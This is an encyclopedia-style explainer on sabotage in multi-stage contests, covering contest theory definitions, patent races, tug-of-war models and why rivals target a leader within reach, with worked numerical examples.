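# Sabotage in Dynamic Races: Milestones, Catch-Up and the Timing of Disruption

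## What a race with sabotage is

Sabotage in a dynamic race is deliberate damage to a competitor's progress during a contest that runs in stages. Economists study it within contest theory, the part of game theory that deals with rivals who spend resources to win a prize. The standard cases are promotions at work, patent races, elections, sport and war, and recent models apply the same tools to firms competing to build advanced AI. A competitor who has fallen behind can work harder, give up, or try to set the leader back. The rules of the race determine whether sabotaging the leader is worthwhile and how late in the leader's progress it remains so.

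### Contest, effort and sabotage

A contest is a competition in which players spend resources they cannot recover to win a prize. In a patent race, for example, neither the winner nor the loser gets its research budget back. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, divides this spending by its purpose. "Effort", or "productive effort", is what a player spends to raise its own chance of winning, and "sabotage" is what it spends to reduce a rival's chance.

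The relevant sense of sabotage comes from the economics of pay. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) studied workers whose rewards depend on how they compare with their colleagues. He defined sabotage, as quoted by Chowdhury and Gürtler, as "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of another". Chowdhury and Gürtler define it as a "deliberate and costly act of damaging a rival's likelihood of winning the contest". Early writers on labour used the word for a deliberate slowdown by badly paid workers.

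Lazear's wording covers unintended harm, such as when a worker ties up a shared machine for a rush job and lowers a colleague's output, while the survey's does not. But the survey's wording is too broad in another way. The players' chances of winning add up to one, so any honest work that raises one player's chance lowers somebody else's. Read literally, "damaging a rival's likelihood of winning" would therefore include ordinary research. Chowdhury and Gürtler plainly do not intend this, since they also describe sabotage as damage to another player's performance. A combined definition avoids both problems: sabotage is a deliberate and costly act that lowers a rival's chance of winning by damaging the rival's progress.

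Player i's payoff is then the chance of winning times the prize, minus what the player spends:

πᵢ = pᵢ(e, s) × V − Cᵢ(eᵢ, sᵢ)

Here V is the value of the prize, eᵢ is the player's productive effort and sᵢ its sabotage. The chance of winning, pᵢ, depends on the effort e and the sabotage s of everybody in the contest. It goes up with the player's own effort and sabotage and down with those of the others. The cost Cᵢ comes off whether the player wins or loses. For sabotage it includes the work of carrying out the act, the work of hiding it, and the punishment if someone finds out. (Chowdhury and Gürtler also allow a smaller prize for losers. V is then the gap between winning and losing.)

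Effort and sabotage are thus two ways to improve the chance of winning, and a player will lean towards whichever improves it more for the resources used. A larger V, the gap between winning and losing, makes both more attractive. This is why Lazear finds, as his main result, that some compression of pay within a group of workers is efficient. A smaller gap gives workers less reason to undermine a colleague, though also less reason to work hard. With three or more players, a saboteur must choose a target as well as an amount, and according to the survey, most sabotage is aimed at the most able player.

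Models differ in how they represent the damage. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025), which models contests between groups, weights sabotage by its effectiveness and subtracts it from "constructive" effort, so each unit of sabotage cancels a fixed amount of work. The players in that model sabotage their own group to stop it from winning. This would not count as sabotage under the definition above, because the damage does not fall on a rival.

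### Acts that resemble sabotage

Cheating is often not sabotage, because it improves the cheat's own performance without worsening a rival's. An athlete who takes a banned drug does not slow the opponent down. The same goes for cutting corners in a technology race. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose in every round between "safe" development, which moves them one step, and "unsafe" development, which moves them one and a half. The game lasts at least five rounds, and each further round has a 20% chance of ending it. The player with more progress at the end wins 100 units. Unsafe development may be reckless, but it takes no steps away from the rival, so it is not sabotage. Sabotage can also be legal. Chowdhury and Gürtler count as sabotage an advertising campaign in which the soup maker Progresso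 drew attention to the monosodium glutamate in its rival Campbell's soups.

Punishment harms its target, but the punisher usually acts because the target broke a norm and often expects no material gain. Punishment is harder to distinguish from sabotage when the punisher also sets the norms. Burma's military junta confined Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party won 59% of the vote in the 1990 general election, and presented the confinement as punishment. Chowdhury and Gürtler class it as sabotage because it removed a political rival.

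Spite is harder to distinguish from sabotage by observation. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put people in groups of four, gave them unequal sums of money through bets and arbitrary gifts, and let them pay between 0.02 and 0.25 units of their own money to destroy each unit of someone else's. Nobody could gain by it, and the players decided only once and anonymously, so they could not benefit from a reputation for toughness. Even so, 62.5% of the subjects destroyed some of the others' money, and the average subject lost 48.7% of her earnings this way. This is not sabotage, because there was no prize to win. But most subjects destroyed at least as much of the richest other player's money as of the second richest's, so an attack on whoever is ahead does not by itself prove a strategic motive, and evidence from real contests may mix spite with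 strategy.

Stealing a rival's work moves the thief forward without setting the victim's work back. The victim's chance of winning falls only as it would if the thief had made the same progress honestly. Chowdhury and Gürtler list the Watergate affair among their examples of sabotage, although it began as a theft. In 1972 Richard Nixon's re-election campaign planned a break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters to collect information that it could use against the Democrats. The plan was deliberate and costly, but copying a document does not in itself set back the campaign that owns it. If the burglars had wanted only to imitate the Democrats' canvassing, the definition would class the whole affair as theft. But Nixon's campaign intended to use the information to damage the Democrats' campaign. That use would be the sabotage, and the break-in was preparation for it.

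### What makes a race dynamic

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls a game static if players choose simultaneously, and dynamic if some choose later and can respond to what others have done. Two employees who each commit in January to a level of effort for the whole year are in a static contest. If they can see each other's results in June and adjust their effort, the contest is dynamic.

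In June they see the position, meaning how far each has come or still has to go. The leader is the player with the fewest steps left, and any player with more is a laggard. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyses a patent race in which the position is a pair of numbers, one for each firm's accumulated research experience.

A milestone is an observable step in a project that changes what the players can do or expect next. In a two-stage version of Fudenberg and colleagues' race, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start on the patentable design, and news of that invention becomes public immediately. The inventor's chance of finishing then rises sharply, and the other firm may decide that continuing is no longer worthwhile. A milestone is decisive if passing it settles the race or gives the leader an advantage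 that the rival cannot overcome.

Players can respond only to progress they can see. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model firms that make interim breakthroughs in private and then choose whether to reveal them. Players may also see progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that can each develop at a full speed of 1 or a slower speed g, and that see each other's progress only after a delay L. A firm that secretly goes at full speed has built a lead of L × (1 − g) by the time its rival notices, and the lead lasts. If the slower speed is half the full speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. A would-be saboteur facing the same delay has to plan around the leader's past position, not its current one.

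The standard way to analyse such a race is backward induction, which means solving a game from its last stage to its first, so that every choice is best given what will follow. Suppose a laggard threatens to wreck the leader's project if the leader passes a certain milestone. The analyst first works out whether carrying out the threat would leave the laggard better off once the leader has passed the milestone. If it would not, a leader who can do the same calculation ignores the threat and carries on. Fudenberg and colleagues consider only equilibria that meet this test, so no firm gives in to an empty threat. The method assumes that players understand the race and expect one another to calculate correctly, which is a demanding assumption for real rivals.

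All of this presupposes that past progress counts. In a memoryless race it does not: the chance of a discovery today depends only on what a firm spends today, however long it has been at work. Fudenberg and colleagues deny that such a contest is a "race" at all, because no firm can ever pull ahead. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, puts both cases into one formula. A firm's rate of discovery at any moment is

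h = λu + γz^ψ

where u is current research effort and z is the stock of knowledge from past effort. The weights λ and γ measure how much each contributes, and ψ fixes whether the contribution of knowledge grows faster or slower than the stock. Setting γ to zero gives the memoryless race. The stock itself grows with new research and decays at a rate δ, for instance because experienced staff leave.

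Doraszelski's model contains no sabotage, but the formula shows what sabotage could destroy. In a memoryless race, an attack can only interrupt current work, and the victim's prospects return to what they were once work resumes. When γ is above zero, an attack can also destroy knowledge, which lowers the victim's rate of discovery even after work resumes. This loss shrinks over time because some of the lost knowledge would have decayed anyway. If the victim keeps its research effort unchanged, a loss of D units of knowledge today leaves it D × e^(−δt) units short after a time t.

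### The points race

The points race is a minimal example made for this reference. The leader needs *a* steps to finish and the laggard needs *b*. In each round, one of the two players, chosen with equal probability, advances one step. The first to finish wins. The players keep the names "leader" and "laggard" even if sabotage or luck later reverses their order.

Write W(a,b) for the laggard's chance of winning. If the leader has no steps left, the laggard has lost, so W(0,b) = 0. If the laggard has none left, the laggard has won, so W(a,0) = 1. Everywhere else the next round brings one of two new positions, each half the time:

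W(a,b) = ½W(a−1,b) + ½W(a,b−1)

The calculation works backwards from the finish. When each player needs one step, the next round decides the race, so W(1,1) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. If the leader needs one step and the laggard two, the leader wins in the next round half the time, and otherwise the players are level, so W(1,2) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. By symmetry, W(2,1) = 0.75. These two values give W(2,2) = ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.5. Similarly, W(3,1) = ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 1 = 0.875, which gives W(3,2) = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.875 = 0.6875.

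| The laggard's chance of winning | Laggard needs 1 | Laggard needs 2 | Laggard needs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader needs 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Leader needs 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Leader needs 3 | 0.875 | 0.6875 | 0.5 |

This arithmetic is much older than game theory. In their letters of 1654, translated as *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*, Fermat and Pascal worked out how two gamblers should divide the stakes of a game they break off early. In one of Pascal's cases, each gambler has put in 32 pistoles, the first to three points takes all 64, and the score is two to one. If the player ahead wins the next point, he gets 64. If he loses it, the two are level and each can claim 32. Pascal therefore gives him the 32 that are safe and half of the other 32, which makes 48, and leaves 16 for his opponent. The opponent's share is a quarter of the stakes, which matches W(1,2) = 0.25.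 Fermat counted the possible outcomes. When one player lacks two points and the other three, four more throws must settle the game, and 11 of the 16 ways they can fall favour the player who lacks two, which gives W(3,2) = 0.6875.

The gamblers could only wait for the next throw. The laggard in the points race can also interfere. The prize is worth V, and an act of sabotage costs c and moves the leader back one step, from a to a + 1. If only one such act is possible, it pays when

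[W(a+1,b) − W(a,b)] × V > c

At (1,2), for instance, sabotage moves the race to (2,2) and raises the laggard's chance of winning from 0.25 to 0.5. Sabotage is worthwhile if it costs less than a quarter of the prize.

Stealing one step's worth of the leader's work would raise the laggard's chance by as much as the sabotage does, since it moves the race from (1,2) to (1,1). But theft shortens the race and sabotage lengthens it, which matters to anyone who cares about when the race ends as well as who wins. Left alone, a race at (1,2) lasts 1.5 more rounds on average. Theft reduces that to one round, and sabotage increases it to 2.5.

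The equal odds in every round are a simplification, because they assume that a player who is far behind tries as hard as one who is close to winning. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) let the players choose their effort as the race unfolds and found that the leader works harder than the follower. This is consistent with the discouragement effect, in which being behind lowers the value of continuing and so reduces the follower's effort.

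## Races and tugs-of-war without sabotage

How soon a laggard gives up depends on the rules of the contest. In some models the smallest lead ends the competition, and in others the laggard fights until the last battle. The laggard's payoff in these models is the baseline for judging sabotage, because a laggard can sabotage the leader instead of quitting.

### When a small lead is enough

The most extreme result comes from the first of three models by Fudenberg and colleagues. Two firms compete for the same patent. A firm's chance of discovery at any moment depends on how long it has spent on research, which the model calls experience, and neither firm can speed up. The patent is worth pursuing for one firm alone, but if both stay in until the end, both lose money on average. If one firm starts earlier, the only equilibrium is for the other to drop out at once, however small the head start.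 Fudenberg and colleagues call this "ε-preemption", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

The argument works by backward induction. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable only once experience has raised the chance of discovery. If both firms kept going, the firm with the head start would be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against an active rival. It would then never leave, and the follower, still short of its own break-even point, would have to drop out. The follower can foresee this, so it has no reason to bear the early losses. This holds even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's, because it has no way of overtaking the leader.

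A follower that can become the favourite may stay in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues use "leapfrogging" to mean overtaking the leader in accumulated progress, as distinct from winning the race through a lucky discovery. In their two-stage race, a follower leapfrogs if it makes the preliminary invention first, and the former leader may then quit. Depending on the costs, the follower may drop out at the start, try for a limited time, or stay in unless the leader completes the first stage early.

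Leapfrogging can also happen without luck, if firms see each other's progress late. In the third model, a firm can stand still, take one step or take two in each period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends. If both firms finish in the same period, the patent goes to the one that has gone further, and a coin toss settles a tie. A firm two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then proceeds at the slower, cheaper pace of one step per period. Level firms race at full speed if the finish is not too far off.

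At a gap of one step, both firms randomise. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. The leader needs one step to finish and the follower needs two. If the leader expected the follower to quit, it would take one step, and the follower could then force a tie by taking two. If the follower expected the leader to take two steps, it would quit. In equilibrium, the leader takes one step 40% of the time and the follower quits 76% of the time. The follower wins in about 5% of cases, compared with 25% at the same position in the points race, and its expected profit is zero. The largest gap at which a follower still competes shrinks as the delay in information shrinks, and with no delay the smallest lead again ends the race.

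In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) remove chance and reach a similar conclusion. Two players take turns to pay for progress towards a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and the rival affects the outcome only in the first stage, if at all. Vickers (1985) sets out this joint work in a doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, and sorts the possible positions into four areas. In each of the first two, one particular player wins regardless of who moves first. In the third, whoever moves first gets so far ahead that the other gives up. In the fourth, the prize is not worth the cost to either player.

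Whether a player is "far enough ahead" in this model depends on each player's distance from the finish line, patience, efficiency and the value it puts on the prize. A player who is further from the line can therefore still make its rival quit if it values the prize much more. Vickers also describes a race in which one player cares only that the other does not win, like a monopolist trying to keep a newcomer out of the market. This aim gives that player a strategic advantage, even though the player cannot damage its rival's work.

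### A race with luck at every stage

Laggards give up less readily when every stage involves luck. Vickers solves a race in which each player chooses how hard to work on the current stage. Working at rate x completes the stage within a short time dt with probability x × dt, and reduces the player's payoff by ½x² per unit of time. The first to complete every stage wins V. A player's best rate of work equals the gain in expected payoff from completing the stage. For example, when each player has one stage left, each expects V/3 from the rest of the race. Finishing would raise a player's payoff by 2V/3, so each works at a rate of 2V/3.

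The table gives the efforts Vickers calculated for a race of up to three stages. The fourth column shows the laggard's chance of winning given those efforts, and the last column shows its chance in the points race.

| Steps left: leader, laggard | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Laggard's chance | Chance at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.667V | 0.667V | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.378V | 0.250V | 20% | 25% |
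| 1, 3 | 0.170V | 0.069V | 6% | 12.5% |
| 2, 2 | 0.359V | 0.359V | 50% | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.308V | 0.190V | 23% | 31% |
| 3, 3 | 0.299V | 0.299V | 50% | 50% |

The leader works harder than the laggard at every uneven position, so the laggard is less likely to win the race than if the two had equal odds at each step. Having a rival close behind can make the leader work harder than being close to the finish does. For example, a leader with two steps left and a rival one step behind works almost twice as hard as a leader with one step left and a rival two steps behind.

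The same figures give the value of a setback for the leader. If a leader with one step left needed two again, a laggard who also needed two would see its chance of winning rise from 20% to 50%, compared with a rise from 25% to 50% in the points race. But level players exert a lot of effort, which offsets part of the gain. Net of effort, the laggard's expected payoff rises from 0.083V to 0.263V, so the setback is worth 0.18V to it. In the points race, where effort does not reduce payoffs, the setback is worth 0.25V.

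Vickers chose the cost and probability functions because they allow an exact solution, and does not claim the results are general. In their later joint paper, Harris and Vickers add that effort rises as the gap narrows. They could show this and the leader's greater effort only under certain conditions for a race of this kind, but their result for the tug-of-war is firmer.

### The tug-of-war

In a race, the leader keeps every completed stage. In a tug-of-war, each win cancels one of the rival's, because the winner is the first player to get a fixed number of battles ahead. Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, give the example of local rulers at the time of the Crusades, who captured fortresses from one another and lost them again.

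A tug-of-war is easier to solve than a race because only the gap between the players matters. With the same costs and the same kind of luck as before, Vickers finds that a player who goes one battle ahead works at the same rate as when the two were level, while the rival's rate halves. At a gap of two, the leader works at half the rate they both worked at when level, and the laggard at an eighth. A player who is n battles ahead wins the next one with probability 2ⁿ/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is 67% for a lead of one, 80% for two and 89% for three.

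Konrad and Kovenock model each battle as an all-pay auction, in which both players pay what they bid and the higher bidder wins for certain. The players prefer an early prize to a late one, and a discount factor δ measures their patience, so a prize of 100 two periods from now is worth 100 × δ² today. In equilibrium, the players fight in at most two neighbouring positions, which they call "tipping states". Everywhere else, both bid nothing and the player with the advantage wins by default.

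Consider an example in which two equal players both value the prize at 100, have a δ of 0.9 and need a lead of two battles to win. When they are level, winning the next battle is worth 81, because the winner will collect the prize two periods later unopposed. Each player bids a random amount between 0 and 81, averaging 40.5, so together they spend 81 on average, which is the full value of winning the battle. The loser then gives up, because winning the next battle would only bring it back to level, where its expected spending would again equal its expected winnings.

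If one player values the prize more, or finds it easier to fight, the tipping positions move towards the weaker player's end. The contest may then begin outside them, in which case the stronger player wins without a fight. At a δ of 0.9, this happens from a level start if one player's prize is worth about 23% more than the other's. At a δ of 0.99, an advantage of about 2% is enough. As players become more patient, their relative strength matters more and their distance from victory matters less.

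People in the laboratory do not give up so abruptly. Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, describe an experiment by Deck and Sheremeta based on Konrad and Kovenock's design. Participants spent less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones, and their spending rose the longer the contest lasted. Deck and Sheremeta offered psychological explanations, but Karagözoğlu and colleagues show that a model with ordinary, self-interested players, in which luck plays a part in each battle, can also explain why the laggard persists.

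### How chance keeps the laggard fighting

A contest success function turns the players' efforts into their chances of winning. The one that Karagözoğlu and colleagues use comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If the players' efforts are x and y, the first player wins the battle with probability

p = x / (x + y)

and the second with probability 1 − p. If neither makes any effort, each wins half the time. A player who contributes a fifth of the total effort therefore has a fifth of the chances, whereas in an all-pay auction it would have none.

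Suppose that winning the next battle is worth 40 to the leader and 10 to the laggard, and that each unit of effort costs 1. In equilibrium, the leader spends 6.4 and the laggard 1.6. The laggard's chance of winning is its share of total effort, 1.6/(1.6 + 6.4) = 20%. That chance is worth 2 to the laggard, so it gains 0.4 by spending 1.6 rather than quitting. In an all-pay auction, the higher bid always wins, so a bid of 1.6 would lose to 6.4, and the leader could keep the laggard from profitably outbidding it by bidding 10.

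That surplus of 0.4 also makes earlier battles worth fighting. In Konrad and Kovenock's example, the laggard expects no profit from the battle at the level position, so it has no reason to fight to get back there. With a Tullock function, it can expect some profit from later battles, so it has a reason to fight for a better position.

In the equilibrium that Karagözoğlu and colleagues find, falling behind discourages a player, but both players still make some effort in every battle. The leader always works harder. As the gap grows, the ratio between their efforts rises and their total effort falls. From a level start, the paper's equations imply that a leader who is one battle ahead makes about 1.6 times the laggard's effort, and the laggard wins the next battle about 39% of the time. When the leader is two battles ahead, the figures are about 2.5 times and 29%. These ratios depend only on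 the size of the lead, so they are the same whether the leader needs one more win or ten.

In their model, costs rise with the square of effort, so the first units add almost no cost and players save little by stopping. But in a contest between two players, noise in the outcomes of battles is enough to keep both exerting effort without this feature. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, make costs proportional to effort and still find that each battle won improves a player's expected payoff, so both players continue to compete.

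Doğan and Keskin, in *A model of intra-group tug-of-war*, show that in an ordinary tug-of-war with several players and a Tullock function, anyone who falls behind two others quits. They also study a tug-of-war between four players in two pairs, where the winner is the first to get two battles ahead of its own partner. After the first battle, the winner's partner does best to spend nothing, while both players in the other pair keep fighting. The first winner spends five times as much as each of those two, so it wins the next battle and the prize with probability 5/7. If it loses that battle, it has an even chance in a final one, which brings its overall probability of taking the prize to 6/7.

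### Discouragement, momentum and catch-up

Writers on contests often cite a high figure like 6/7 as evidence of several effects at once. The discouragement effect means that the laggard tries less. Momentum means that an early win raises the winner's chance of winning later stages. Catch-up means that the gap closes, which happens when the laggard makes progress of its own, the laggard copies the leader, or the leader suffers a setback.

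A leader can be likely to win overall without having momentum, meaning a better chance than its rival of winning the next battle. In a tug-of-war that requires a lead of three, with even odds in every battle, a player who is one battle ahead wins two times in three because it needs two more net wins and its rival needs four. With the efforts in Vickers's tug-of-war, its chance in the next battle rises from 50% to 67%, and momentum adds 14 percentage points to its chance of overall victory, raising it to 81%.

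In that case momentum comes from discouragement, but each can occur without the other. If the leader and the laggard cut their effort in the same proportion, the odds of the next battle would stay even. Conversely, the winner can learn something from an early success that makes later successes more likely, even if the loser tries as hard as before. A run of wins in a real contest may not be evidence of momentum, because the better player tends to win both early and late.

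Catch-up can happen despite both effects, because a discouraged laggard still wins some battles. In the two-stage patent race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987), the leader does more research than the follower, and both firms increase their efforts if the follower catches up. If the laggard leapfrogs the leader, the old leader may become discouraged instead.

### What restores the laggard's effort

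Luck and the chance to leapfrog both give a laggard hope. Intermediate prizes instead reward a battle win even if the overall prize is out of reach. A firm that is losing the race for a patent might still earn money from a partial result. In their review of earlier models, Deng and colleagues list both intermediate prizes and uncertainty about each player's cost of effort as remedies for discouragement. If costs vary from battle to battle, the laggard may have a low cost in a battle where the leader's is high.

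Whether a laggard keeps fighting depends partly on what it expects to happen if it loses. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in a later version of *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, contrast their results with those of McAfee, who assumed that the loser suffers a penalty as well as missing the prize. The losing side then has reason to spend effort on delaying defeat, even if it has no prospect of recovering. Fighting in McAfee's model therefore intensifies when one side is close to final defeat, whereas in Konrad and Kovenock's model it occurs only where neither side has a major advantage.

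Imitation lets a laggard close the gap without repeating all of the leader's work, which may keep it in the contest. Grossman and Shapiro consider a case where the leader sells the follower a licence to its results. But easy imitation also makes it less attractive to be first, which may slow the contest. Billette de Villemeur studies markets where firms can wait for a rival to innovate and then copy. If demand grows fast and is volatile, each firm tends to wait for the other to innovate, and patent law should stop imitation from becoming too cheap. If growth and volatility are low and firms would otherwise imitate too much, the law should make copying expensive enough that they race to be first.

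### How much of the prize the players spend

Economists call the share of a prize that players use up in fighting for it "rent dissipation". It is a rough measure of how contested a race remains. In the all-pay tug-of-war, rent dissipation is 100% if the players start in perfect balance and zero if they start outside the tipping positions.

Deng and colleagues study contests in which each battle involves luck. They prove that two players never spend the whole prize if the contest can end after a finite number of battles. For the Tullock function, the players spend at most 1 − (1/4)^L of the prize, where L is the smallest number of battles that can settle the contest. The 1/4 is the share of the prize that each of two equal players can expect to keep from a single battle, since each wins half the time and spends a quarter of the prize. The limit is 75% if one battle can settle the contest,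 94% for two and 98% for three.

Although this limit approaches 100%, a very long tug-of-war does not consume almost the entire prize, however large a lead the rules require. The laggard becomes discouraged long before the finish, and the leader then spends little to advance. Vickers's tug-of-war has different costs but shows the same pattern. His equations imply that the players together spend 33% of the prize if a lead of one is enough, 52% for a lead of two, 59% for a lead of three, and never more than 61%.

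Deng and colleagues trace this ceiling to a property they call exchangeability: only the number of wins matters, not their order. It holds in a tug-of-war and also in a best-of-five match, where winning the first game and losing the second leaves a player in the same position as losing the first and winning the second. An early win therefore never loses its value, and an early leader can keep building its advantage. By contrast, when the prize goes to the first player to win K battles in a row, a single defeat erases the leader's progress, so the laggard always has a reason to continue. As K grows, the players' spending approaches the full value of the prize.

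The general condition, called "transient dominance", is that with a probability of at least 1 − ε, both players reach a position where their own expected payoff is at most a fraction ε of the prize, though not necessarily at the same time. When ε is small, this means each side almost certainly looks beaten at some point before the contest ends. If the condition holds, the players spend more than 1 − 4ε of the prize, which is more than 80% when ε is 0.05.

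Before a player reaches its weak position, it has spent effort and won nothing, and from there it can expect at most ε of the prize. The chance that it avoids the weak position is at most ε, and even then it cannot gain more than the whole prize. Each player can therefore expect at most 2ε of the prize at the start, and the two together at most 4ε. They expect to spend the rest on effort. Deng and colleagues also prove the converse, that the contest must have transient dominance if the players spend more than 1 − ε of the prize.

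Players in a tug-of-war spend almost the whole prize if the contest has some fixed chance of returning to the level position after each battle and the lead required for victory is large enough. The same happens in a contest of many rounds in which outside shocks repeatedly force the current leader to defend its position. The leader starts each defense with a large advantage, as it may need one win where the challenger needs several in a row. But over enough rounds, a challenger will almost certainly succeed. Deng and colleagues compare this to markets in which a new technology undermines an established firm, as smartphones did to Nokia and digital cameras to Kodak. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because nobody has measured how much the firms spent relative to what they could have won.

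## Why a leader within reach is the main target

Being ahead never makes a player worse off in a race without sabotage, but it can when three or more players are able to set each other back. Gürtler and Münster (2010), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, study a contest in which a player one step ahead of two tied rivals is certain to lose, while a player three steps ahead is certain to win.

Three players compete over two rounds. In each round, a player can advance one step at no cost and can also push one rival back one step at cost c. The players choose at the same time, and they see everyone's position between the rounds. Whoever is furthest ahead after the second round wins the prize V, without having to reach a finishing line. Ties are broken at random. Gürtler and Münster assume that c is less than V/18, so the cost of sabotage is small compared with the prize. The examples below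 use a prize of 36 and a sabotage cost of 1.

### The last round

Backward induction starts with the second round, where everyone advances because a step has no direct downside and can no longer provoke an attack. These steps cancel out, so the result depends on the gaps after the first round and on who sabotages whom.

If all three players are level, there is an equilibrium in which they attack in a circle: the first pushes back the second, the second the third, and the third the first. They end up level again and each wins a third of the time, for an expected payoff of 12, or 11 after paying for the sabotage. A player who didn't sabotage would certainly lose, because its intended target would finish a step ahead of everyone else.

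If one player leads by a step and the other two are level, both of them attack the leader, who ends up a step behind them. If the leader pushed one rival back, the other would still win, so it spends nothing and gets 0. Each rival wins half the time and gets 17 on average. If only one of them attacked, all three would tie. The second attacker therefore raises its own chance of winning from a third to a half, which is worth 6 and costs 1.

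A leader two steps ahead of two level rivals does much better. Their two attacks only bring it back level with them, and by pushing one of them back, it wins half the time and gets 17. A leader three steps ahead would still be in front after two attacks, so its rivals don't attack it and it gets the full 36.

The table shows what each player can expect from the last round in the equilibria that Gürtler and Münster describe.

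| Position before the last round | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three level | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| First leads by 1, the others level | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| First leads by 2, the others level | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| First leads by 3 or more | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| First two level, third 1 behind | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| First two level, third 2 or more behind | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| First leads by 1, third 1 behind second | 11 | 11 | 11 |
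| First leads by 1, third 2 or more behind second | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| First leads by 2, third 1 or more behind second | 36 | 0 | 0 |

A leader is within reach if the rivals' remaining moves, including sabotage, can still cancel its lead. This depends only partly on the size of the lead. In the table, a one-step lead is worth nothing if the two rivals are level with each other, 11 if one is a step behind the other, and 35 if the third player is too far back to have a chance. In the last case, the third player will not attack the leader because that would only help somebody else, and the second player cannot overtake the leader by itself.

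The rivals may also need to coordinate. It takes two attacks to bring back a leader who is two steps ahead, and one alone is wasted. So there is another equilibrium in which neither rival attacks and the leader collects the whole prize. Gürtler and Münster set it aside because both rivals would gain by agreeing to attack together. Against a one-step lead, the rivals don't need to agree, since a single attack produces a tie.

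Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, gives a more general reason for attacking the strongest rival. Suppose a player must beat two rivals to win a contest, and would beat the weak one nine times in ten and the strong one three times in ten. If an attack turns a loss to the strong rival into a win, the player will usually win the contest, because the player usually beats the weak rival anyway. Turning a loss to the weak rival into a win helps much less, since the player will probably still lose to the strong one. Münster proves that, under common assumptions about luck, destroying a unit of a stronger rival's output always raises the saboteur's chance of winning by more than destroying a unit of a weaker rival's.

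### Why nobody moves first

All three players are level in the first round. If nobody advances or attacks, they are still level in the last round and each can expect 11. If one player advances without attacking while the other two stand still, that player leads by one step and can expect 0. A player who instead attacks without advancing becomes one of two front-runners with a laggard one step behind, which is worth 8, or 7 after deducting 1 for the attack. Doing both leaves the players one step apart, which is worth 11, or 10 after the same deduction. Each player therefore does best to stand still if the other two do.

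The players refuse a free step forward in the first round only because of the threat of sabotage in the last. If sabotage were impossible, all three would advance in both rounds, making six steps in total, and each could expect 12. When sabotage is possible, each player expects only 1 less, but all the output is lost, because the players make just three steps, all in the last round, and undo every one of them.

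There is also an equilibrium in which everyone advances in the first round and nobody attacks until the last. It depends on what the players expect to happen if one of them falls behind. According to the table, a player who stays put while the others advance can expect 17, compared with 11 from advancing, because the two front-runners will attack each other. But the same position has other equilibria. In one, the laggard attacks front-runner A, A attacks front-runner B, and B attacks either A or the laggard with equal probability. The laggard can then expect only 8, so it would have done better to advance.

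Gürtler and Münster consider this equilibrium less plausible than the one in which everyone stands still. They argue that when players are at different positions, the natural target is a rival who is ahead. Attacking the player in last place makes sense for B only if B is fairly sure that the other attacks will cancel A's lead. If every player has to attack a rival who is ahead, nobody wants to advance in the first round and the equilibrium breaks down. Their argument is about what people find obvious, since B loses nothing by tossing the coin and all three players can expect 11 in either equilibrium.

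### More players and more stages

A more general version of the model gives a firmer result. It allows three or more players and two or more stages. Players choose how much effort to make and how much to sabotage each rival. Effort and sabotage both now reduce the player's own payoff, and each further unit reduces it by more than the last. The player with the highest final output wins. That output is the player's starting position plus its effort, minus the sabotage it has suffered, plus a random amount that nobody knows until the end.

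Gürtler and Münster assume that, whatever has happened before, the players are close enough in the last stage for everyone to work and to attack every rival. In equilibrium, all players must then have the same chance of winning. If the leader had a better chance than one of the laggards, a third player could improve their own chance by shifting a little sabotage from that laggard to the leader. The shift would add no cost, because the cost of sabotage depends only on its total amount.

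The amount of work and sabotage in the last stage does not depend on earlier progress either. Each player i works until

C′ᵢ(eᵢ) = gV

and sabotages until

S′ᵢ(total sabotage by i) = gV / (n − 1)

where C′ and S′ are the costs of one more unit of effort and of sabotage, n is the number of players, and g is the increase in a player's chance of winning from one more unit of its own progress when everyone is level. The second formula divides by n − 1 because progress helps against every rival, while an attack helps against only one.

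Suppose there are three players, the prize is 36, g is 1/18, and the costs of work and sabotage each equal half the square of the amount. Each player then works 2 units and does 1 unit of damage in the last stage. If one player starts the stage a step ahead, the other two aim most of their sabotage at it. The leader loses 5/3 of a step and the others lose 2/3 each, which cancels the one-step lead. The other two can cancel any lead of up to 1.5 steps. If the lead is larger, the leader keeps some advantage even though they aim all their sabotage at it.

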